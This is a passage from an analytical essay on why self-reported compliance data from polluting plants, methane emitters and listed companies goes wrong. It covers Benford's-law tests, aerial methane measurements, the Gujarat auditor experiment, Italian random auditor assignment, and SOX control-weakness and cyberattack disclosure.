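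The EPA has punished plants that filed nothing, while the FDA has never punished the sponsors of unreported trials. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) reports that in the inventory's first five years the EPA carried out more than 3,200 inspections and fined 683 plants for failing to report. It also describes a Minnesota enforcement drive that uncovered many non-filers. Most were small polluters, so adding their releases barely changed the totals.

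ProPublica found that when the EPA penalises a plant over the inventory, it is almost always for failing to report rather than for reporting a wrong number. To prove that an estimate is wrong, the agency would need a measurement, and usually nobody has taken one. In the deterrence condition, *p* is substantial for a plant that files nothing and close to zero for one that files a bad estimate.

### Reductions that happen on paper

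Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, and supporters of disclosure laws have cited the fall as evidence that publicity makes companies pollute less. Some of the fall may be due to the reporting thresholds. Suppose a plant uses 10,200 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, which is below the threshold, and releases 3,900. It no longer has to file a form, so the database total drops by 4,000 pounds even though the plant's releases fell by only 100.

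The national data do not show how often this happens, because plants do not have to report how much of a chemical they use. Massachusetts requires plants to report this, and its form also has an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical, which about a third of such plants answer. The economist Lori Bennear used the usage data and these answers to estimate the missing releases. She explains the method in a paper (under her earlier name, Snyder) for the EPA workshop volume *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). For her low estimate, she assumes that a plant releases nothing once it drops below the threshold, as most users of the data do. For the high estimate, she assumes that it keeps releasing the last amount it reported, and for a middle one she extends its earlier trend.

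On the high estimate, reporting thresholds account for 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, adds that ranking plants into four equal groups, from cleanest to dirtiest, could misplace a plant up to 45% of the time. Both figures are upper bounds and probably well above the true values, since a plant that is cutting its use of a chemical is unlikely to keep releasing the same amount. But a reported national decline of 45% is much less impressive if even a quarter of it comes from plants that stopped filing.

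Changes in the rules can have the same effect. The EPA accounts for additions to the chemical list by graphing trends only for chemicals that were reportable throughout the period. Other changes are harder to account for. When the EPA announced a small fall in releases for 2004, the campaign group OMB Watch pointed out that most of it came from a change in how mining companies had to report. Without that change, releases would have risen slightly, according to its *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions*.

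The EPA cut the reporting threshold for mercury to 10 pounds in 2000 and for lead to 100 pounds in 2001, because small amounts of these metals persist and build up in living things. In 2006 it loosened the rules by letting more plants replace the full form with a short certificate that gives no quantities. The agency estimated that this would affect less than 1% of the pounds released nationwide. Congress's audit office, the GAO, objected that the loss of information would be much larger in some places than the national average, and Congress reversed the change in 2009.

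### Air monitors and first digits

If plants were releasing less, the air around them should have become cleaner. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reported air emissions of 12 chemicals with readings from EPA monitors within 50 kilometres. The large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings.

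A mismatch of this kind suggests that the reports were wrong but does not prove it. A monitor also picks up emissions from traffic, small workshops and plants below the reporting threshold. If the reporting plants produce 40% of the benzene in a town's air and cut their emissions by half, the monitor will show a fall of only 20%, even if every plant reported accurately.

The second test did not depend on the monitors being near the right plants. It used Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many large sets of numbers. When the numbers range over several orders of magnitude, the share that begins with the digit *d* is often close to

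log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*),

which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9. A quantity that grows at a steady rate shows why. It has to double to get from 100 to 200, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends far longer among numbers that begin with 1. People who make up numbers, or round them to something convenient, tend not to reproduce this pattern.

De Marchi and Hamilton first examined the concentrations measured by monitors. Where the first digits of a chemical's measurements became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, they expected a similar pattern in the plants' reports for that chemical. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern. Both chemicals are heavily regulated, so a high figure could have had bad consequences for a plant, and the researchers concluded that plants were not estimating these emissions accurately. The discrepancies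 were less serious for the other ten chemicals.

Failing the test is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show which plants are at fault or whether they meant to deceive. Harmless reporting practices can also skew the digits. For most chemicals, a plant with a small release may tick a range on the form, such as 11 to 499 pounds, and the EPA then records the midpoint, 250. If a few hundred plants tick that range, the data will contain a surplus of 2s.

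Passing the test proves even less. If every plant reported half of what it released, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant doesn't change the pattern. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that total releases from 7,684 plants in flood-prone areas fitted the law and treated this as validating the data, but the result is only evidence against widespread fabrication. It doesn't show whether the industry's emission factors are all too low, which is the more likely problem.

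Reporting of lead appears to have improved after the EPA lowered the reporting threshold in 2001. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the digits in plants' reports moved closer to Benford's law, although the chance of an audit and the expected penalty both seem to have fallen. They suggest that the new rule made plants invest in better record-keeping, and that the public had become more worried about lead. But the rule also stopped plants from reporting lead in ranges and brought in many smaller users, and these changes could explain part of the shift even if plants' estimates had not improved.

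### Errors in both directions

The evidence of under-reporting is strongest for oil and chemicals. Texas's environmental regulator found that petrochemical plants in the state released more toxic chemicals than they reported. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Who's Counting* applied those findings to the whole country and estimated that emissions of chemicals such as the carcinogens benzene and butadiene were four to five times the inventory's figures. This estimate comes from a campaign group and assumes that plants elsewhere made errors as large as those in Texas.

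Later measurements at refineries make the general claim more believable. Since January 2018, the EPA has required refineries to measure benzene with a ring of monitors around the site. If the yearly average attributable to the refinery exceeds 9 micrograms per cubic metre at any monitor, the company has to find the source and fix it, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2020). The group's news site, Oil & Gas Watch, reported on a study that used the monitor readings and found signs that some refineries had under-reported their benzene emissions, by as much as 28 times in the worst case. The exact multiple is doubtful because turning a concentration at the fence into a yearly total requires assumptions about the wind, but those assumptions are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

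The evidence is mixed. Currie and Schmieder cite a 1998 audit of plants whose reported releases had changed sharply, in which changes in operations and production explained more than 90% of the reductions. They also cite a 2007 study that found systematic under-reporting by the aluminium industry. Data quality probably varies a great deal by industry and chemical, so an average for the whole inventory would not be very informative.

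Some plants report too much. While ProPublica was mapping cancer risk from industrial air pollution, a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, showed up as one of the worst sites in the country. The factory had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. The EPA assumed that about a fifth of this was hexavalent chromium, a potent carcinogen. That would be about 390 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016, but the factory had told Oregon's regulator that it released 0.53 pounds that year.

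The lower figure was right. From 2016 Boeing had counted all the chromium in the materials it bought, without subtracting the chromium that stayed on the aeroplanes or ended up in pollution-control equipment, which was most of it. EPA staff noticed the figures and contacted the factory, which said the data were accurate, and they apparently took the matter no further. Boeing promised to correct its reports only after a journalist had interviewed 39 people and obtained thousands of pages of records.

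For four years, the factory filled in the form and confirmed its chromium figure when asked, so a count of completed fields would have shown full compliance. The figure was wrong by a factor of hundreds. Oregon got a better answer because it requires plants to submit the calculations behind their estimates, and its engineers check them. Requiring and checking calculations costs far less than putting an instrument on every chimney, and would have exposed Boeing's mistake to anyone who read them.

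ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 plants that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 companies that responded, 29% said they had made errors. Some had put a number in the wrong place, and others, like Boeing, had confused what they bought with what they released. The 29% is not an error rate for the whole inventory, because a list of the highest reported risks will contain more than its share of overstatements, and companies are much more willing to correct numbers that overstate their pollution than numbers that understate it.

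Errors can also arise after the EPA receives the forms. In 2019 the agency's inspector general found that its public database gave wrong totals for 2013 to 2017 because it did not properly include chemicals released through public sewage works. The inspector general warned that nearby communities and researchers would not always get accurate information, in an alert quoted in *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (Price, 2019). The plants had done nothing wrong. The inspector general found the error by comparing the public totals with figures the EPA had supplied separately.

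### What cross-checks catch

The EPA checks new forms in two rounds. In the summer its staff contact plants with very large releases or big changes from the year before. In the spring they look for odd patterns, such as identical figures several years in a row, and compare the forms with records that plants and others file under different laws. EPA's *TRI Connections* describes four of these comparisons:

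| Other source | What prompts a query |
|---|---|
| National inventory of air emissions | The plant appears there with a release that is missing from its TRI form, or the two amounts are very different |
| Reports required by water pollution permits | The same, for releases to water |
| Lists of hazardous chemicals stored on site | The plant holds enough of a chemical to exceed a threshold but filed no form for it |
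| Electronic records of hazardous waste shipments | The plant sent or received a chemical that it did not report |

For the 2023 data, the two rounds identified almost 2,000 possible errors, about 40% of them through comparison with other programmes. Plants responded by submitting around 1,000 revisions or late reports and withdrawing about 50 forms.

The last two comparisons are especially useful for identifying plants that are required to report. A plant that never files is missing from the inventory, but it may have told the local fire service what it keeps in its tanks. The comparisons of quantities are weaker than they look, because if a plant used the same bad emission factor for both reports, the two will agree even though both are wrong.

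A better check uses a number that did not come from whoever filled in the form. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management* tries a simple version, combining the mercury that American coal-fired power stations reported with separate data on their activity. An implausibly low rate of mercury would be a reason to inspect a station. Europe has similar gaps in reporting. The same article cites a 2014 European Environment Agency assessment which found that some plants on Europe's register had under-reported pollutants or not reported them at all.

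### Methane: company estimates against aircraft and satellites

The best independent checks so far are for methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. Large American emitters report it to the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which is separate from the Toxics Release Inventory. Oil and gas companies have traditionally estimated much of their methane emissions by counting pieces of equipment and multiplying by an average leak rate.

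This method fails when a few sites leak far more than the rest. Suppose a company has 1,000 well sites and reports 1,000 kilograms an hour, based on an average rate of 1 kilogram an hour per site. At each of ten sites, a tank hatch has stuck open and is leaking 200 kilograms an hour. The true total is about 3,000 kilograms an hour, even though the company may have counted every valve correctly and completed the whole form.

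Three large studies measured methane emissions directly. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) scaled up ground measurements taken near individual sites and checked the results against aircraft readings. *Quantifying methane emissions from the largest oil-producing basin in the United States from space* (Zhang et al., 2020) used a satellite to study the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined 15 aerial surveys of six producing regions.

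| Study | Area | Methane lost, as a share of gas produced | Compared with official or inventory-based estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | Whole country, 2015 | 2.3% | About 60% higher |
| Zhang and colleagues | Permian Basin, 2018–19 | 3.7% | More than twice as high |
| Sherwin and colleagues | Six regions | 2.95% on average | About three times as high |

The three multiples are not directly comparable, because the studies cover different places and years. Aircraft take snapshots, mostly in daylight, when crews are more likely to be venting gas for maintenance. The official figures in the last column are government estimates that draw only partly on company reports, so the table does not show the size of any one company's error. But the studies used different instruments, and all found that the official method's estimates were too low. Sherwin and colleagues also found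 the pattern in the invented example, with fewer than 2% of well sites producing most of the methane from wells in 11 of their 15 surveys.

Regional losses ranged from 0.75% to 9.63% of the gas produced, a spread that a single national leak rate would hide. This uneven error is worse than a uniform one, because investors could still tell which company was cleanest if every company understated its methane by the same factor.

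Under President Biden, the EPA rewrote its methane reporting rule, Subpart W, to bring reports closer to measured emissions. Reported emissions could rise without any more gas escaping. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, describes industry meetings at which speakers prepared companies for this. One consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times. Another, in the spring of 2026, expected the updated requirements to produce an increase of roughly 16%. If the second forecast is more accurate, most of the gap between reported and aircraft-measured emissions will remain. The gas producer EQT has already cited the new rule as one reason its reported emissions rose in 2025.

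### The reporting programme in 2026

In September 2025 the Trump administration's EPA proposed to abolish the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program for most industries and to suspend it for most of the oil and gas sector until 2034. In August 2026 Santarsiero still described the overhaul as expected. Many oil and gas companies had publicly asked the EPA to keep the programme. The documents she cites, which the National Security Archive obtained through freedom-of-information requests, show that the industry also pressed the agency to loosen the methane rule.

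The two requests are consistent, because a company gains from having an official emissions figure to show investors and gains more if the calculation method produces a low one. Santarsiero quotes an energy analyst who told a trade group in 2023 that the stricter rule would be a "major PR headache".

The EPA has also stopped publishing its annual national greenhouse gas inventory, missing two years in a row. *The University of Maryland steps up* (Lyon, 2026) reports that a research centre at the university has produced a replacement. Satellites and aircraft can keep measuring methane whatever the EPA decides, but if companies stop reporting, researchers will have no current company figures to compare with those measurements.

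## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Aircraft and satellites exposed the methane gap because someone other than the gas companies took the measurements. A third-party audit, in which an outsider checks an organisation's report or its compliance, is a cheaper way to get independent figures. But the organisation usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing that arrangement makes auditors more honest.

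### The usual system

The Indian state of Gujarat has required pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a standardised report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

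The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed four people with relevant degrees and could take on at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The Board could strike off an auditor for filing a false report, and it could close a plant that submitted no audit or cut off its water and electricity.

A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants under the usual system paid about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements. The Board considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audit requirement scrapped on the grounds that the Board was ignoring the reports, but it lost.

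An auditor who lied faced a large penalty (*F* in the deterrence condition), but the probability of incurring it (*p*) was very low because nobody repeated the measurements.

### What the researchers changed

Working with the Board, Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one. The new system had four parts:

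1. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
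4. From the start of 2010, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

To set the pay, the researchers scored each pollutant as

(auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. If an auditor reported 140 units, the backcheck found 220 and the standard deviation was 100, the score was −0.8. A perfect match scored zero. After averaging the scores across pollutants, the researchers paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

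### How the researchers measured false reports

Backchecks in the treatment group could not show how much auditors lied under the usual system, so towards the end of the second year the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of control plants as well. They did not warn the auditors, pass the results to the Board or use them to set anyone's pay. The researchers then had two readings of the same pollutant at the same spot, one from an auditor and one from someone with no stake in the result.

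The clearest example is suspended particles in chimney gas, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% above it. The backchecks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

Auditors reported a cluster of plants just below the limit, but the backchecks did not show one. The backchecks would have shown it too if it had an innocent explanation, such as plants cutting pollution only as far as the law demands or officials setting the limit where most plants already were. Auditors also reported too few very clean plants, which suggests that many wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

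The table compares the two groups at the end of the second year. The last three rows cover all pollutants together, and their treatment figures are approximate because they come from the study's regression estimates.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, backchecks | 19% | 14% |
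| All readings within the limit, auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between auditors and backchecks | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still reported far too many particle readings just under the limit. The 29-point gap may not hold exactly for the whole control group, because the researchers chose control plants for backchecks partly to cover auditors who worked under both systems.

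Those auditors provide some of the best evidence in the study. Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year and 15 in the second. The researchers compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that readings under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The same firms reported differently within the same year, depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check their work.

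### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. On average, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which hides the difference between the two.

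For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a fifth of a standard deviation was about 40 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. That is more than the legal limit of 30, but the average reading at those plants was 191, so a plant could make a large cut and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

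Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Slightly dirty plants therefore risked little from an honest audit. The size of the average fall is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

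The new system did not solve non-filing. About 30% of treatment plants submitted no audit in each of the two years, compared with 26% of control plants in the first year and 36% in the second, and these differences could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that especially dirty plants in the control group were avoiding audits. Better auditors can make the submitted reports more accurate, but someone else has to pursue the plants that don't file.

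Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, since auditors and the people checking them could learn to collude.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed, because random assignment, central payment and backchecks all began together in the same plants. Testing each separately would have required far more plants than the two regions had.

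The parts probably depend on one another. If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. If a randomly assigned auditor earns less than the measurements cost, the auditor will skip them.

The study weakens two simpler explanations. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the whole effect, because the same firms behaved differently in the two groups. A firm's extra income cannot explain that difference either, because the firm would have had the money while working in both. The higher fee also did not make honest work especially profitable, since it was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price and the researchers estimated that actually doing the work added about 26,000 rupees in costs.

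The accuracy bonus is easier to examine because it began a year later. Just as it started, reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group and to earlier trends. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the main result, because the bonus covered every treatment plant from the same date, so there was no comparison group with the rest of the new system but no bonus. Auditors also received a new allocation of plants that year and saw how the formula would have scored their earlier work, and either could have changed their reports without the extra money.

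The evidence on backchecks is similarly suggestive. Auditors who had recently had a reading backchecked in a control plant reported more accurately in other control plants, apparently because they realised that backchecks could happen there too.

This uncertainty matters to governments that adopt only some of the parts. Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice, and plants now pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and their clause on monitoring auditors' performance does not mention repeat measurements. Another clause refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project, which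 seems to conflict with random assignment. A country could follow these rules exactly and still lack much of the system that worked in the experiment.

### Audits that require judgement

If the first reading of a chimney's smoke was honest, a second person can measure it ten days later and get a similar answer. Many audits require judgments that can't be checked by measuring again. An auditor of a carbon offset, for example, may have to decide how much forest people would have cut down without a conservation project. A backcheck would produce a second opinion, and two honest experts might disagree. Tying pay to agreement could reward auditors for guessing each other's answers.

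Carbon offsets show how badly audits of this kind can go. Cynthia Giles, a former EPA official, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor, examined 95 projects on Verra, the largest voluntary carbon registry. They found that 64% of Verra's active auditors had approved at least one of the projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). In a related article, *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), Giles and Coglianese warn that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real cuts in emissions.

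The researchers deliberately chose projects that earlier work had flagged for overstating their benefits, as Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025) explains, so the 64% is not an error rate. Still, it makes it hard to blame a few bad firms. Giles and Coglianese blame the way developers select and pay their auditors, and the Gujarat result makes that plausible. But the offset data cannot show that independent auditors would have done better, because the question itself is so difficult.

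A reform in Italy provides better evidence because it changed who chose the auditor without changing the pay rules. Every Italian municipality needs professional auditors to certify its budget. They also advise on tax collection and spending, and many of their more than 200 tasks a year require judgement. Mayors effectively chose the auditors until a 2011 law replaced that choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between the end of 2012 and 2015. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) used these staggered dates to compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched, across 5,603 municipalities.

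Most of the old ties between auditors and towns disappeared after the reform. Before it, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% were reappointed for a second term; afterwards, both figures were about 1%. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this by collecting over 20% more property tax, mainly from previously untaxed property, without cutting spending.

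This suggests that independent selection can help even without a central pool of money, bonuses or measurements that anyone can repeat. The evidence is less direct than Gujarat's because nobody audited the same budgets a second time. The study shows that towns behaved differently, but not that the audit reports became more accurate. Italian auditors could also influence a budget while officials were still drafting it, whereas many auditors only see the finished report. A national court reviewed the auditors' reports both before and after the reform, so the auditors never worked entirely unchecked.

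When the work is specialised, choosing auditors at random from a wide pool may make them more independent but less expert. In a newer version of the study, Vannutelli finds that the reform did more good where the auditor had more expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. The trade-off between independence and expertise is likely to be sharp for the audits that Illinois will require of large AI developers, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the pool of technical experts as small. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) had already proposed that a regulator choose AI auditors or pay them from a central fund.

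Independent selection also has opponents with an obvious interest in ending it. In December 2019, during budget negotiations with the national government, Italy's large municipalities won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

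## Securities disclosure: control weaknesses and cyberattacks

Listed American companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. But they face more legal pressure to report honestly than drug sponsors or chemical plants do, because investors can sue them over misleading statements and executives can go to prison for signing false accounts. Even so, many failed to report cyberattacks and weaknesses in their own financial controls.

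### How listed companies report

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US stock markets. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for investors. After that it files annual reports (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q), and a short notice (8-K) within days of certain events, such as the departure of a chief executive. The SEC can easily spot a missing annual report because it knows which companies are registered, but it has much more trouble noticing when a company leaves a fact out of a filing.

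A company's duty to disclose a fact often depends on whether the fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the company must weigh the event's probability against its size. A 10% chance of losing a $400 million contract has an expected cost of $40 million, which matters a great deal to a company worth $500 million but hardly at all to one worth $500 billion. No fixed percentage determines materiality, and the company makes the first judgement itself.

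The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot use this rule to sue over a "pure omission", where a company says nothing on a subject, even if another rule required it to disclose the information. The SEC can still penalize the omission, but a company worried mainly about investor lawsuits is safer leaving a subject out than disclosing it incompletely.

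The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify every annual and quarterly report. Wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Act also created a board to inspect audit firms and requires the SEC to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. When SEC staff find something odd, they send a comment letter asking the company to explain or correct it, and they later publish the correspondence. These letters resemble the EPA's queries to factories. Staff can catch gaps or contradictions in a filing, but they rarely have their own figures to compare with the company's.

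### Control weaknesses that companies did not report

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to report every year on whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. These controls are routines such as having a second person approve large payments. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on them. Managers must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go uncaught. A company can have such a weakness for years before any error occurs.

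Outsiders cannot see unreported weaknesses, so counting the reported ones tells them little about compliance. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) addresses this problem by studying companies that later restated their accounts. Suppose a company publishes its 2006 accounts, discovers in 2008 that it counted some sales twice, and issues corrected figures. If the double counting happened because nobody compared the sales ledger with the shipping records, that weakness existed in 2006, and the 2006 control report should have disclosed it.

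Rice and Weber selected restatements that they could trace to control weaknesses, then checked the control reports filed with the original, misstated accounts. Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had not corrected them. The share reporting a weakness also fell over time. The SEC had already voiced concern about a decline in reported weaknesses, and Rice and Weber conclude that the decline may not mean that controls had improved.

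The 32.4% figure covers only companies whose weaknesses led to errors that somebody later caught. It could be too low for companies in general, because a company that reports a weakness promptly may fix it before it causes an error, and so never restate its accounts. It could also be too high, because a company that hides its weaknesses may also hide its accounting errors.

Some of these companies may not have known about the weakness, but the pattern of which companies failed to report suggests that incentives also played a part. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise outside capital, paid their auditors more for non-audit work, were larger, or used one of the biggest audit firms. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a history of accounting problems, had an auditor who put in more effort, or had recently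 changed auditor or managers. A new finance chief, for example, can attribute the weakness to the previous one. Rice and Weber are cautious about the result for big audit firms, because auditors also influence whether a company restates its accounts.

*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* found a similar pattern in 2004, the first year of reporting. It compared 56 companies that reported weaknesses only in an amended report with 344 that reported them in the original. The late reporters were more often large and more often used a big audit firm, and a higher share of the fees they paid their auditor was for non-audit work.

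Companies took little risk by not reporting a control weakness. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined the consequences for companies that restated their financial statements. Of the 659 companies in the study, 134 (about 20%) had reported material weaknesses before restating, according to Global Compliance News (2015). Those that had reported a weakness were more likely to face penalties such as investor lawsuits than those that had not. There was weaker evidence that they were also more likely to face SEC sanctions.

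The researchers think the difference arises because a company that has reported a weakness cannot later plausibly claim that it was unaware of the problem, so the disclosure becomes evidence against it. Part of the difference might also arise because the companies with the worst problems were the most likely both to admit them and to get sued. Either way, the deterrence condition seems to favor silence here, since the saving from silence (*S*) includes a lower risk of penalties. Rice and colleagues call for stricter enforcement, but they concede in a press release from the American Accounting Association that control reporting "involves a high degree of judgment" and would be hard to police.

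### Cyberattacks that outsiders uncovered

Until 2023 the SEC had no specific form for reporting a cyberattack. It advised companies to disclose attacks that did material damage, and each company decided whether an attack met that standard. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, describes their study of how companies used that discretion.

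Outsiders sometimes revealed attacks that companies had not disclosed. Customers and card companies revealed a theft of card data from the retailer Target before Target confirmed it. Hackers who had stolen encrypted passwords from LinkedIn posted them online to get other hackers' help cracking them, and LinkedIn then acknowledged the breach. The researchers used cases like these as a sample of attacks that companies had known about but not disclosed.

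The sample includes 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but did not disclose it before an outsider did. In the other 86, the company treated the attack as immaterial after it came to light, and share prices barely moved, which suggests that most of those companies were right. The table compares the first two groups, with share prices adjusted for market-wide movements.

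| Average for each group | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Share price change after three trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price change after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity of the attack, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Company's own damage estimate, as a share of its market value | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

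The researchers conclude that companies disclose mild attacks and withhold severe ones. The share prices support this, but two other factors could explain part of the gap. Investors may punish the concealment as well as the attack, as the researchers' own estimates suggest. Outsiders are also more likely to notice a large theft than a small one, so the hidden attacks that came to light may be worse than those that stayed hidden. The severity scores and damage estimates don't depend on how investors react to concealment, but they could still be skewed by which attacks were discovered. They are also weaker evidence, because the severity gap is small and only 32 companies in the two groups gave a damage figure.

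Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers own up. In their model, investors mark down a silent company's shares by the probability that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager discloses an attack only if it did less damage than this markdown. Suppose the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and that cut-off. The cut-off is then twice the average disclosed loss, and the probability is

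(2 × 0.72%) ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%.

So managers disclose only once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that something has happened. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread, without which the method gives a minimum of 20%. Even 20% is far more suspicion than most companies face on an ordinary day, so silence was usually the better choice and unravelling never began.

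Companies that withheld news of cyberattacks had fewer analysts covering them. They had also reported more control weaknesses under Section 404 in earlier years, which the researchers treat as a sign of poor governance. Rice and Weber's results complicate that reading, because a company that reported no weaknesses may have had some and not disclosed them.

Companies seemed more likely to disclose attacks where the rules were clear. About half of US states required companies to notify the state attorney general of certain breaches, whether or not investors would consider them important. Companies incorporated in those states withheld about 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere, but the difference could be chance because the first group included only 51 attacks. A follow-up by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were more likely to trade on their private knowledge of an attack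 before the news came out when disclosure depended more on their own discretion than when state law clearly required it.

### The 2023 rule and its movable deadline

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a specific disclosure duty for cyberattacks, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must disclose an attack within four business days of determining that it is material, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The US attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety.

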